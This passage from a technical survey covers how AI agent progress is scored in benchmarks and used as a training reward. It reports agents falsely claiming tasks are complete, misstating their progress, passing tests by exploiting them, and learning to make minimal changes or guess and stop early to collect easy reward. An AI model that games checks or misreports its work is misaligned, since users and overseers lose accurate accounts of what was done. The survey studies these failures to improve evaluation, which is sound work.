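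NimCritic predicts completion separately because ordering states well doesn't show whether the last one is good enough. A progress model that stops at 0.9 on finished tasks can order every frame correctly and still reject every success. On runs with several subtasks, GPT-6-Sol reached a correlation of 0.96 when given the subtask boundaries, slightly above NimCritic's 0.95, but its completion accuracy was 0.65, compared with NimCritic's 0.93.

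Those boundaries explain much of NimCritic's lead in ordering. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, finds them from the complete video. Without them, NimCritic's combined score for the two directions fell from 0.95 to 0.55 on runs with several subtasks. With the same boundaries, Robometer's score rose from 0 to 0.79. An agent in the middle of a task has no complete video, so the higher figures apply to reviewing finished runs.

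Training on imperfect runs helped, as the argument about missing failures predicts. On another benchmark, adding them to a basic set of robot recordings raised completion accuracy from 0.42 to 0.88. But adding videos of people handling objects instead raised it to 0.86, so the benefit may come partly from more varied data. NimCritic found 97 percent of the successful runs that people had selected in a large robot evaluation. That figure doesn't measure false positives, and Xu and colleagues did not train a robot with NimCritic's scores.

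### Agents that state their own progress

A language-model agent can report its own progress. In *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the agent names its current stage in words, such as "find the knife", before each action. It keeps the same stage until that stage is complete. Instead of the full history, it remembers the actions it has tried during the stage and a few observations it has chosen to save.

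The training data consists of successful runs. For most household and science tasks, language models or people identified the actions essential for success. Where the recorded agent took a useless action, training replaces it with the next essential one. Across eight text environments, the trained agent completed 81.0 percent of tasks, compared with 65.4 percent for the best earlier method. It took 9.5 steps on average, compared with 13.0 for another earlier method.

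A separate test on the ALFWorld household tasks shows where the gain came from.

| Training method | Success | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate every action | 48.5% | 14.5 |
| Imitate only essential actions | 80.5% | 11.9 |
| Replace useless actions with the next essential one | 84.5% | 8.2 |
| Also state the stage and keep a selective memory | 90.0% | 8.1 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing which actions to imitate. The stated stage and the shorter memory together added 5.5 points. Jiang and colleagues do not measure whether the stated stages are correct.

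Simply asking a model to estimate its progress can lower its success rate. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* found that on WebShop, doing so reduced DeepSeek's success from 57.4 to 53.5 percent and GPT-5.1's from 42.8 to 36.3 percent. Showing the models example runs with progress estimates written after the outcome was known raised success to 59.6 and 47.3 percent. The same examples with random numbers and invented reasons gave 57.8 and 45.3 percent, so some of the gain came from the examples themselves.

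The researchers then trained smaller agents to estimate progress at every step and to revise all the estimates once the run was over. The agents were rewarded for the outcome, for gains in the revised estimates, and for agreement between the original and revised estimates. Their success on WebShop was 5.8 to 11.6 points higher, depending on model size, than that of agents that also stated their progress but were trained on the outcome alone. Part of this gain came from the preparatory training on example runs. At their best, agents with that preparation but without the progress rewards scored 4.7 to 6.6 points below the full method.

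The evidence that these estimates are accurate is weaker. The revised estimates were on average 6 to 32 points higher in successful runs than in failed ones, while the gap for ordinary agents was below 2 points. But the revised estimates came from agents that already knew the result, while ordinary agents made theirs during the run. The agents that knew the result also had instructions to end near 100 percent after a success and generally to avoid falling values. In one failed run, the agent mistook a Henley T-shirt for a dress shirt, put its progress at 100 percent and bought the shirt.

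Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, checked such reports directly, though with general-purpose models rather than these trained agents. They had models in τ²-Bench add one of four stage tags to every message to the customer, then replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment to find the true stage. In telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87 percent of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 5.8 to 11.5 percent of the time in between. In most of the wrong reports from this middle period, the model named a stage the task had already passed, and in others it falsely claimed that the task was complete.

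The newer GPT-6 Astra's mid-task reports were all correct once the researchers removed formatting that their checker couldn't read. After completion, only 48.1 percent of its reports were correct, when it tended to report that work remained. A model could also complete a task while reporting its progress inaccurately. In one run, GPT-5.5 solved the customer's problem, although both of its mid-task reports wrongly indicated that it had not yet changed anything.

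## Partial credit as an evaluation score

Once an agent stops, a program can compare the files, records or web pages it left behind with what the task required, so a benchmark doesn't have to rely on the agent's own reports of its progress. If the work meets only some of the requirements, the benchmark's designers have to decide how much credit, if any, to give it.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced a *progress rate* for this purpose. Most language models at the time had success rates near zero on hard tasks, which made it difficult to tell them apart. The progress rate after step t is

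r_t = max over i ≤ t of f(sᵢ, g)

Here f(sᵢ, g) is a number between 0 and 1 for how closely state sᵢ matches the goal g. This works when a program can compare the two directly, as with tables. For other tasks, people divide the goal into K subgoals, and the rate becomes

r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) Σ f(sᵢ, g_k)

where f is 1 if the state matches subgoal g_k and 0 otherwise. Putting a clean egg in the microwave, for example, has four subgoals: open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. An agent that has only opened the fridge scores 0.25.

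The progress rate is the highest score an agent has reached so far in an attempt, so it never falls. This makes it suitable for measuring how far an agent got, but it hides later damage. In the online shop with the strict rule, an agent that changed the speaker first would keep its score of 0.5 even though the order was closed. AgentBoard also scores block-stacking by similarity to the goal, which the Sussman anomaly shows is a poor guide to how many steps remain.

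Subgoals cause another difficulty when a task has several good solutions, because an agent that takes an unexpected route may not reach the listed subgoals. The AgentBoard team edited about 5 percent of its problems so that each goal had a unique sequence of subgoals. Designers who test agents on ordinary office work can't simplify it this way.

### One run, three scores

Suppose a benchmark for updating an employee's file has ten checkpoints: logging in to the personnel system, opening the right employee's file, and entering each of eight new details. An agent logs in, opens the file of a different employee with the same name, and enters all eight details correctly. If the last eight checkpoints test only the values entered, the agent passes nine of the ten.

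| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Average all ten checkpoints | 0.9 |
| Give zero if a critical checkpoint fails | 0 |
| Count a checkpoint as failed if one it depends on has failed | 0.1 |

The plain average gives 0.9 to an agent that has overwritten the wrong person's file. Under the zeroing rule, opening the right file is critical, so the agent scores zero, the same as one that never logged in. Under the prerequisite rule, the eight details count only if the agent opened the right file, so it gets credit only for logging in.

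Mind2Web 2, a benchmark of long web searches, uses the zeroing rule. If all critical items pass, the score is the average of the non-critical ones. Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, considered this rule for their 120 PowerPoint tasks and rejected it. In one task, the agent had to add a circle for a fourth virtual processor to a slide and update a diagram. It added the circle in the wrong place and left the diagram alone. The Mind2Web 2 rule would have given this attempt zero, so Gandhi and colleagues chose a milder formula:

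score = max(0, C − 0.3 × (1 − N))

C is the average score of the critical items, and N is the average score of the others. Failures on non-critical items, such as untidy formatting, can lower a group's score by at most 0.3. If a group contains only one kind of item, its score is the plain average of its items.

The score from this formula depends heavily on which items the designer calls critical. In the personnel example, the same work by the agent still scores 0 if opening the right file is the only critical item, but it scores 0.5 if logging in is critical too and 0.8 if there are five critical items.

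*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) applies the prerequisite rule to 300 tasks on 20 web applications. People write the criteria for each task and specify which depend on which. A task counts as a success only if every criterion passes, and the best agents succeed 62.3 percent of the time. The share of criteria passed is a secondary score.

A prerequisite can even account for the closed order in the online shop. If the benchmark's designer makes credit for the new speaker depend on the new address, changing the speaker first scores 0 and changing the address first scores 0.5. But the designer has to know the shop's rule and include it. Prerequisites also magnify the grader's mistakes, since one wrongly failed item cancels the credit for everything that depends on it.

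Some designers calculate partial credit but don't rank agents by it. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can work like senior engineers, gives a score for partial progress, but its leaderboard uses only the share of attempts that pass every crux and critical criterion. An otherwise strong attempt can fail because of a single confident claim that the work doesn't support.

### High scores for unusable work

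*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for 140 tasks that involve several Mac applications. Each task has two to seven checkpoints, and the partial-credit score is the share that pass. Some agents used only the screen, mouse and keyboard, while others used OpenClaw, software that also lets a model run commands and use ready-made skills.

| Model | How it worked | Tasks completed | Score |
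|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Screen only | 48.6% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3VL-32B | Screen only | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3VL-32B | OpenClaw | 5.7% | 21.8% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | Screen only | 1.4% | 12.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Screen only | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | OpenClaw | 0% | 4.9% |

GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, passed roughly 30 percent of the checkpoints in the tasks it failed. The two UI-TARS models completed the same small number of tasks, but the larger one passed more checkpoints. With Qwen3VL-32B, OpenClaw raised the partial-credit score by about 3 points while the number of completed tasks fell from 11 to 8, so whether it helped depends on which measure is used.

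InternVL3.5-14B couldn't produce tool calls in the format OpenClaw needs and stopped after one step. It still scored 4.9 percent because some checkpoints test whether the agent has left existing files and labels intact. These checkpoints therefore make weak agents look better than they are. If both UI-TARS models earned the same 4.9 points for leaving files and labels intact, the larger one earned 8 points for actual work, twice the smaller one's 4.

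Designers can remove this free credit. According to *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026), Automation-Bench ignores any check that was already satisfied at the start and is still satisfied at the end. An idle agent therefore gets no credit. If the agent breaks something that was in order, the check for it counts as a failure.

The gap between partial and full success is much wider in KNOWS, a set of 110 tasks that Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) present in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*. An agent has to research a topic on the live web and turn the results into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. An average task has about six checkpoints and about 25 steps in total. The table shows the paper's four measures. Its example is an attempt at a task with two checkpoints, in which the agent gets both steps right in one checkpoint and four of the eight steps right in the other.

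| Measure | Calculation | Example | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 only if every step is correct | 0 | 2.7% |
| Successful checkpoints | Share of checkpoints with every step correct | 0.5 | 35.4% |
| Checkpoint fraction | Share of correct steps in each checkpoint, averaged over checkpoints | 0.75 | 70.0% |
| Step fraction | Share of all steps that are correct | 0.6 | 64.7% |

The best agent was Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, running Claude Opus 4.7. It completed 3 of the 110 tasks, though a reader who saw only its checkpoint fraction might think it does most of the job. One of its slide decks had a checkpoint fraction of 0.54 and a step fraction of 0.59, but Gill and colleagues call the deck a visual mess and practically unusable. The share of fully successful checkpoints, 0.14, reflected its quality much better.

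On the other hand, the success rate of 2.7 percent may be too low, because one wrongly failed step is enough to fail a whole task. In a sample of 100 steps, the automatic graders agreed with an expert on 82. If they wrongly failed just 2 percent of correct steps, independently of each other, a flawless 25-step solution would pass only about 60 percent of the time. The team confirmed that the graders accept its own solution to every task, but the graders could still reject a different good solution.

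Some of the gap also arises because the chances of passing each check multiply over a long task. *ProductWebBench* (2026) tests whether agents can keep changing a website without breaking it. In two sets of runs with the same agent software, agents passed 65 and 70 percent of the checks but completed fewer than 1 percent of the tasks. If an agent had a 70 percent chance of passing each of nineteen independent checks, it would pass all of them only about once in 900 attempts.

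PPT-Eval directly tests how well graders measure partial progress. People prepared attempts at 30 tasks and labelled how far each had got. The graders' scores fell in the right range for all the attempts with no progress and 89 percent of the perfect ones, but for only 44 percent of those with some progress and 62 percent of those with significant progress. The graders were therefore least accurate in the middle of the range, which is what partial credit is meant to measure. However, many of the errors were between the two middle groups, and the scores still ranked attempts much as people would.

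### When the leader depends on the measure

When agents perform similarly, the choice of measure can decide which ranks first. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 simulated banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. Half the tasks were assignments with no further messages from the user, and half were conversations with a simulated bank employee. The score was zero if the agent failed a mandatory requirement, and otherwise reflected how many requirements it met.

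| Model | Assignments: mean score | Assignments: full passes | Conversations: mean score | Conversations: full passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 55.0% | 0.439 | 42.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 38.5% | 0.510 | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 42.0% | 0.538 | 44.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 34.0% | 0.426 | 36.5% |

On the assignments, Gemini has a higher mean score than Opus but fewer full passes. In the conversations, Sol completes more tasks than Gemini but has a lower mean score, because only 3 of Sol's 200 attempts earned partial credit, compared with 31 of Gemini's.

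GPT-6.1 Sol also graded the requirements that need judgement. When Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same attempts instead, Gemini overtook Opus for the highest mean score in the conversations, 0.571 to 0.566. Opus had the most full passes under both judges. The margin was small and the differences between models in the conversations were statistically inconclusive, so the change of leader is not evidence that either judge is biased. The judges agreed on 96.4 percent of the criteria they assessed in these tasks, but a few disagreements can change the order of models with scores this close.

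Changing the grader doesn't always change how agents rank. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from a different model family gave scores about 11.5 points higher but ranked the agents identically. The differences between agents were statistically clear in that case. Anyone who has set a minimum score for using an agent still has to adjust it when the grader changes.

### Checking the records or reading the transcript

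A benchmark can check the state an agent leaves behind, or a person or model can judge the agent's work from the transcript. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* illustrates the risk of relying on the transcript with the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty. A judge that reads only the agent's answer might accept it.

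ThinkingBox runs each attempt in a fresh copy of a simulated business and checks the records at the end. In the quiet-room task, the request must appear on the booking and the support ticket must be marked as solved. A language model judges only whether the agent told the guest that the room was subject to availability, since an agent can phrase that in many ways. The order of the agent's actions usually doesn't matter. A test that required one order would fail an agent that looked at the ticket before the booking.

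In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used this system to test 18 models on 507 tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. They multiply the results of a task's checks, each 0 or 1, so one failed check fails the whole task. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 66.5 percent of single attempts, but it passed all 20 attempts on only 47.5 percent of the tasks. Many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. A normal ending and a series of successful tool calls are therefore poor evidence that the agent has completed the task.

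Microsoft sorted the failures of an earlier group of models by their main cause. Most, 77.5 percent, began with a tool error or an unsuccessful look-up from which the agent didn't recover. In 12.1 percent, the agent made the wrong change to a record, and in 2.5 percent it never attempted the required change. Faulty answers, including premature claims that the matter was resolved, accounted for the other 7.9 percent. An agent can also report success after making the wrong change, so none of these figures is the rate of false success reports.

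Checking the final records has limits too. In one Bank-World task, a customer has sold a truck and wants to keep some of the money for payroll and use the rest to repay a credit line. The agent has to ask how much to keep. The answer is $6,000, and an agent that guesses this amount leaves the same balances as one that asked. Bank-World fails the guess because the agent moved the money without the customer's instruction. To detect the guess, the grader needs a record of what happened before the payment as well as the final balances.

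The checks must also cover the right details. In another task, the agent had to divide $40,000 among three business partners. In fifteen attempts, it paid out exactly $40,000 but overpaid one partner by $165 and underpaid the other two. A check on the total would have passed all fifteen.

WebArena-Pro uses only a program to check criteria that have one unambiguous answer. For other criteria, a program checks the application's data or the agent's answer, a second set of rules checks the pages the agent visited and the actions it took, and a language model then reads the transcript. Such a criterion passes as soon as one of these checks succeeds. This accepts correct solutions that the program wasn't written to recognize, but it also gives a wrong solution several chances to pass.

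People also have difficulty judging progress from logs alone. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, asked annotators to rate the progress of 96 attempts using only the logs. Attempts that passed the official tests averaged 8.86 out of 10, and those that failed averaged 7.88. The logs often didn't show which fault in the finished file had caused the failure.

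### Differences among failed attempts

Qin and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for partial credit. In one of their examples, three attempts at the same spreadsheet task met three, five and nine of the nine requirements, but all would score zero under pass/fail scoring because they failed the official tests. The attempt that met all nine according to its log still produced a file that the tests rejected.

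Their method has a language model write a checklist for each task from the instructions and the official tests, before it sees any attempts. Another model then marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain", using only evidence in the log. The agent's own claims don't count. The score is

score = yes / (yes + no)

The score leaves out items without enough evidence. Qin and colleagues can also add the official result as one more item. The failed attempt that met all nine items then scores 9/10, and no failed attempt can receive full marks. In a small test, four attempts that did no substantial work all scored zero.

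When people preferred one of two attempts at a task, the checklist matched their preference 73 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a single overall rating by the same model. The checklist was also somewhat better at distinguishing official passes from failures, although the uncertainty range for that difference narrowly included zero.

Partial credit can be used to test whether written instructions, called skills, help an agent. Qin and colleagues compared matching attempts with and without a skill. In 879 pairs, both attempts failed, so pass-or-fail scoring showed no difference. The checklist score was more than 0.1 higher with the skill in 20.9 percent of these pairs and more than 0.1 lower in 18.7 percent. Because gains and losses were almost equally common, many of the differences may reflect variation between attempts. The individual checklist items are still useful for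 finding out what went wrong.

The approach works less well when the important evidence isn't in the log. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software issues, the successful and failed attempts received the same score in 58 of 74 pairs. In one pair, both attempts met all three requirements in the issue description, and only the official tests revealed that one of them was wrong. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the successful attempt scored higher in 40 of 69 pairs and lower in only 2. One failed attempt to publish a software package had the right name, version and working function, but the agent hadn't built the package or started the server. The attempt scored 0.67, which fairly describes the work done, although the user still can't install the package.

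### A measured quantity is different from a count of subgoals

Pass-or-fail scores can also hide differences among agents that succeed. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored released results from eight benchmarks. One of them, ALE-Bench, has 40 programming contests that award points for solution quality. The table shows how many statistically distinct groups the ten best models formed under different scoring rules.

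| Scoring rule | Groups among the top ten |
|---|---|
| Contest performance, the official score | 3 |
| Pass for matching the median human contestant | 1 |
| Partial credit up to the median human, none beyond | 1 |
| Credit beyond the median human as well | 3 |

Nearly half of all attempts beat the median human, so a score that stops rising at that level discards most of what distinguishes the best models. Partial credit below the median doesn't recover those differences. Raising the threshold to the contest winner's result splits the top ten newer models into two groups, but it gives 89 percent of the older models zero on every contest.

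Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a graded score. For a positive quantity J, such as the speed of a program, it is

score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

The score measures improvement on a logarithmic scale, where J_base is a starting level and J_ref is the level a human or expert reached. It ranges from 0 to 3, and an attempt that fails the benchmark's validity check gets 0. If an expert made a program four times as fast, an agent that makes it twice as fast scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes it sixteen times as fast scores 2. Every doubling earns the same credit, so a few enormous improvements don't dominate the average.

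Graded scores don't improve every benchmark. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scoring divided the top ten into four groups, while graded scoring produced three. On SWE-fficiency, where agents speed up existing code, partial credit below the expert's level helped most, raising the number of groups among seven models from four to five. The benchmark's official score is also continuous, but it didn't separate the models at all because its averaging method lets failed tasks dominate.

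These results support measuring how good a working solution is, but they don't show that counting subgoals is a good measure of unfinished work. A program that runs twice as fast is useful even if an expert could have made it four times as fast. Making only half of the requested changes to an online order may be useless to the customer, or worse than making none if those changes close the order. Most agent tasks have no quantity like speed to measure. Dong and colleagues found one in the tests for 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, but in none of the samples they examined from SWE-bench Verified, τ²-Bench and the desktop-task benchmark OSWorld.

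When a test does measure a quantity, keeping only the pass or fail result can hide important differences between attempts. Dong and colleagues ran four models on 13 of those Terminal-Bench tasks and recorded the numbers that the tests normally discard. Three of the models tied on passes and failures. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, every attempt by these three passed, but the median speedup was 10.9 times for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two. The measurements also drew attention to two attempts by the fourth model that had passed by exploiting the test.

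A single quantity can still mislead if the task has several requirements. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, an agent passes only if every metric reaches its target at the same time. Some agents beat the human reference on the final score without passing, while others passed with a final score no better than the reference.

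## Partial credit as a training reward

Training an agent on partial credit for unfinished tasks makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned the credit, whereas using partial credit only to score a benchmark doesn't change the agent. Training this way lets an agent learn from tasks it has never completed, but it can also teach the agent to earn the easiest credit and then stop.

### Crediting the turn that passed the check

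ProCredit, the training method from Ma and colleagues, reuses checks that the developer already has. Its main test environment, AppWorld, simulates everyday apps, and each task comes with tests of the final state. During training, the method reruns these tests after every turn. It leaves out tests that pass before the agent has done anything, so progress starts at zero. If Φₜ is the share of tests passed after turn t, the reward for that turn is

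rₜ = c(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

with c = 0.5. Breaking a passed check costs as much as passing it earned.

The method then assigns credit at two levels. For the whole attempt, it adds the turn rewards to the outcome reward and, like GRPO, compares the total with the totals from other attempts at the same task. For each turn, it adds up the rewards from that turn to the end of the attempt and subtracts the average of these sums over every turn of every attempt. A turn's advantage is the sum of the two results.

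In the paper's example, a user wants to move a wake-up alarm to 6:00 and switch off two others, called Gym and Work. In attempt A, the agent reads the list of alarms and says the task is done. In attempt B, it moves the alarm and switches off Gym but leaves Work on. Both attempts fail, so a group of only these two would provide no training signal under GRPO. ProCredit assigns the following advantages.

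| Turn | Checks passed afterwards | Rewards from this turn on | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read the list | 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.85 |
| A: declare completion | 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.85 |
| B: read the list | 0 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| B: move the alarm | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| B: switch off Gym | 2 of 3 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| B: declare completion | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.57 |

Reading the list passes no check, but in attempt B it gets full credit because all the progress comes after it. A useless turn in the same place would get the same credit. Because B did better than A overall, training also reinforces B's premature claim of completion, though less than B's other turns. If the group also includes a successful third attempt, every turn in B has a negative advantage.

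Among groups in which every attempt failed, 54.9 percent showed usable differences in progress with a 4-billion-parameter model and 38.6 percent with a 9-billion-parameter model. The models learned nothing about progress from the rest.

### The missing zero at the end

As with any potential at γ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, so the turn rewards over T turns add up to c(Φ_T − Φ₀). Since Φ₀ is zero, the total reward for an attempt is R + cΦ_T, which is the outcome reward plus half the final share of checks passed.

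But the guarantee of policy invariance requires the final potential to be zero, and ProCredit doesn't meet that requirement. Setting it to zero would give attempts A and B the same total and remove the comparison between failed attempts, so Ma and colleagues keep the final potential and prove something weaker. A success always totals 1.5 and a failure at most 0.5, so if some policy can complete the task every time, the policies with the highest expected total are exactly those that always succeed.

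If no policy can complete every task, an agent may score higher by completing fewer tasks and earning more partial credit. In the online shop with the strict rule, an agent that always changes the speaker first never completes an order but averages 0.25, while one that completes 16 percent of its orders and leaves the rest untouched averages 0.24. Training would then favour the first agent. The assumption that some policy can complete every task fails even if customers only sometimes hang up early. It holds in AppWorld, which is deterministic and has a reference solution for every task, although even there training may not find the best policy.

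### What ProCredit gained

Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 90 AppWorld tasks. They tested the agents on 168 tasks with familiar apps and 417 that included new ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with familiar apps first.

| Training | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 / 10.7 | 19.5 / 12.6 | 37.3 / 27.8 |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 66.3 / 46.5 | 72.8 / 60.8 | 75.0 / 66.7 |
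| Best of four outcome-only methods | 67.5 / 49.1 | 77.0 / 63.1 | 78.5 / 66.7 |
| GRPO with final progress added | 65.4 / 47.8 | 74.8 / 62.2 | 76.4 / 65.1 |
| ProCredit | 71.5 / 53.0 | 78.2 / 63.9 | 78.7 / 68.1 |

The gain over the best outcome-only method is about 4 points for the smallest model. For the largest, it is well within the variation between training runs. Larger models less often fail every attempt in a group, so partial credit helps them less.

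GRPO with final progress added gives each attempt the same total credit as ProCredit does, but spreads it evenly over the turns. It did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO. Rewarding how much of the task an attempt completed was therefore not enough to produce ProCredit's gain, which came from crediting individual turns.

Discounting later rewards undid the gain. With γ = 0.95 in the turn-level sums, task completion with familiar apps fell by 3 points for the smallest model and 13.5 for the largest. Each extra turn, even a necessary look-up, cuts the credit that earlier turns receive for later rewards by 5 percent. On the hardest tasks, the 9B agent's attempts shortened from 31 turns to 24, and its success rate fell from 19.4 to 9.8 percent.

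In ToolSandbox, a second environment, ProCredit beat GRPO by 2.4 to 3.6 points. The test had only 21 tasks, so each gain amounts to less than one task.

### When a near miss beats a success

AppWorld's checks accept any route to the right final state, but such checks rarely exist for the intermediate steps of a long calculation or proof. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* instead takes its checkpoints from one worked solution per problem. These "reasoning points" are intermediate results, such as a lemma, followed by the final answer. Each stretch of the agent's reasoning earns a reward for the new points it reaches.

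Suppose a reference solution has ten points, each worth 0.1, and the last is the correct answer. One run matches the first nine points but gets the answer wrong, so it earns 0.9. Another gets the answer right by a different route that matches only two of the intermediate points, so it earns 0.3. Training on this reward would favour the failed run.

The method fixes this by recording which points depend on which. It also counts a point as reached once the run has reached every point that depends on it. If point 6 is the only one that uses point 5, a run that establishes point 6 some other way gets credit for point 5 too. All points lead to the answer, so reaching the answer earns all ten. The successful run now scores 1, and the failed one still scores 0.9.

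Like ProCredit, the method keeps the final potential of failed runs, and its proof that the best policies stay the same assumes that at least one policy always succeeds. But it leaves a smaller gap between the rewards for success and partial progress. An agent that always collects nine points but never finds the answer averages 0.9, which is more than the 0.85 averaged by an agent that solves 85 percent of problems and collects no points on the rest. Under ProCredit's formula, the same agents would average 0.45 and about 1.28.

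The method also assumes that progress can't be lost. That suits mathematics, where a proved lemma stays proved, but not the online shop, where one change to an order can block the next.

The paper proves that when an agent reaches each of n points with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio in outcome-only training shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). At p = 0.8, going from 20 to 40 points reduces the ratio to about a ninth. Rewarding each turn avoids this exponential decline. The researchers then trained a small model on artificial word problems of three lengths and used a Gemini model to judge which points each run had reached.

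| Training reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Likelihood of the reference solution | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Points, one total per run | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, credited to each stretch | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Crediting each stretch did slightly worse than rewarding only the outcome on the short problems, but it was the only method that clearly helped on the longest ones. Results on real mathematics were less striking. The model trained with credit for each stretch solved 45.9 percent of held-out problems on the first try, compared with 44.1 percent for GRPO, but GRPO scored higher on the 2025 AIME competition, 56.0 percent to 53.5 percent.

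In another experiment, the researchers used problems that the untrained model had not solved in 16 attempts of 8,000 tokens each. An agent trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens did better than one trained with a limit of 8,000 when both later had 16,000. The agent trained with 8,000 had learned to guess an answer and stop early. The paper suggests that the pressure to finish within the limit caused this. At 4,000 tokens no run succeeded, so all the reward came from intermediate points.

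### The share of unit tests passed

Programming tasks usually come with many tests, so the share of tests passed looks like ready-made partial credit. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with one given only for passing every test. The experiments used contest problems, three starting models and two training algorithms, and kept everything but the reward the same.

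In the main experiment, the share-of-tests reward sped up early learning but did not improve the final result. The model trained with it solved 40.9 percent of new problems on the first try, compared with 40.6 percent for the model trained with pass-or-fail reward. With 16 tries, the figures were 55.6 percent and 57.6 percent. The other comparisons showed no reliable gain either.

One problem is to replace each entry in a grid with the product of all the other entries, reduced by a fixed modulus. A program that multiplies everything together and then divides passes 84 percent of the tests, then runs out of time because the numbers become too large. No small correction would fix it. Another program scores lower even though it uses the right method and has a logical error that needs only a small fix.

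Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in 392 problems on which every sampled program had failed. A language model sorted the programs into those that needed small repairs and those with an unsuitable approach. Both kinds appeared for 318 problems, and in 36.5 percent of these, the best unsuitable program passed more tests than the best repairable one. In 57.4 percent of all 392 problems, training would have reinforced at least one unsuitable program while discouraging a repairable one.

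They also tried annealing, using partial credit for the first 256 of 768 training steps and pass-or-fail reward after that. This scored 40.6 percent on the first try and 57.8 percent with 16 tries, almost exactly the same as using pass-or-fail reward throughout. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help either.

Partial credit did help in Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, which trains models to revise their own contest programs. Their reward is

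(k/n)²

where n is the number of tests and k is how many the program passes before its first failure. Getting halfway earns 0.25 and getting 90 percent of the way earns 0.81, so early tests are worth little. A 4-billion-parameter model that began at 62.7 percent on one benchmark reached 64.2 percent with pass-or-fail reward, 68.2 percent with the unsquared share and 70.4 percent with the square.

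The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they use different training problems and count tests differently. Fu and colleagues' model learned very little from pass-or-fail reward, so partial credit had more room to improve it. Their score also counts only the tests a program passes before its first failure, so passing later tests can't raise it.

### Agents that learn to leave things alone

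Repairing existing software adds another difficulty, because most of the tests already pass and are there to catch damage, while only a few check the requested repair. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that training on the plain share of tests passed soon collapsed in this setting. The reward favoured agents that changed as little as possible, because the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for progress, and 58.3 percent of positive credit went to patches that left the share of passing tests unchanged.

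The CodeLift method groups tests that have identical results across all sampled patches. It weights each group by the share of patches that fail it, counting patches with the same results once. Suppose a project has 97 tests that already pass, 20 of which cover one feature, and three new tests for the repair.

| Patch | Share of tests passed | CodeLift score |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing important | 0.97 | 0.5 |
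| Makes the repair but breaks the feature | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Makes the repair and breaks nothing | 1 | 1 |

The 77 tests that every patch passes get no weight. The other two groups each get half the weight, although one has 20 tests and the other has three. The weights shift as the agent improves and more tests become easy.

CodeLift also saves a copy of the code whenever the agent runs its own tests, and scores that copy with the official tests. A useful edit can then earn credit even if a later edit breaks something. On SWE-bench Verified, the trained agent solved 38.3 percent of issues on the first try, compared with 34.6 percent with pass-or-fail reward. Without the saved copies, it solved 35.8 percent. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the rate rose from 16.5 to 20.2 percent, and nearly all of that gain came from the new weights.

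Xu and colleagues also tested a softer form of gating. The reward is the harmonic mean of the share of old tests passed and the share of new tests passed, which is zero if either share is zero, so a patch that changes nothing important gets no reward. This prevented the collapse, but the agent did no better on SWE-bench Verified than with a pass-or-fail reward.

Training on pass-or-fail reward can collapse too. In *SWE-Master* (2026), agents kept rechecking their work instead of submitting it, so they received zero despite partial progress. The researchers then adjusted the reward according to why an attempt stopped.

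Developers can also create checkpoints inside a program. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives partial credit for stages such as loading the data and training a model. A separate copy of a small language model adds print statements to the agent's program, and the reward depends on which of the printed messages appear in the output. The agent in training mustn't add the print statements itself, because it could print "loaded data" without loading any.

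### Rubrics and the price of easy points

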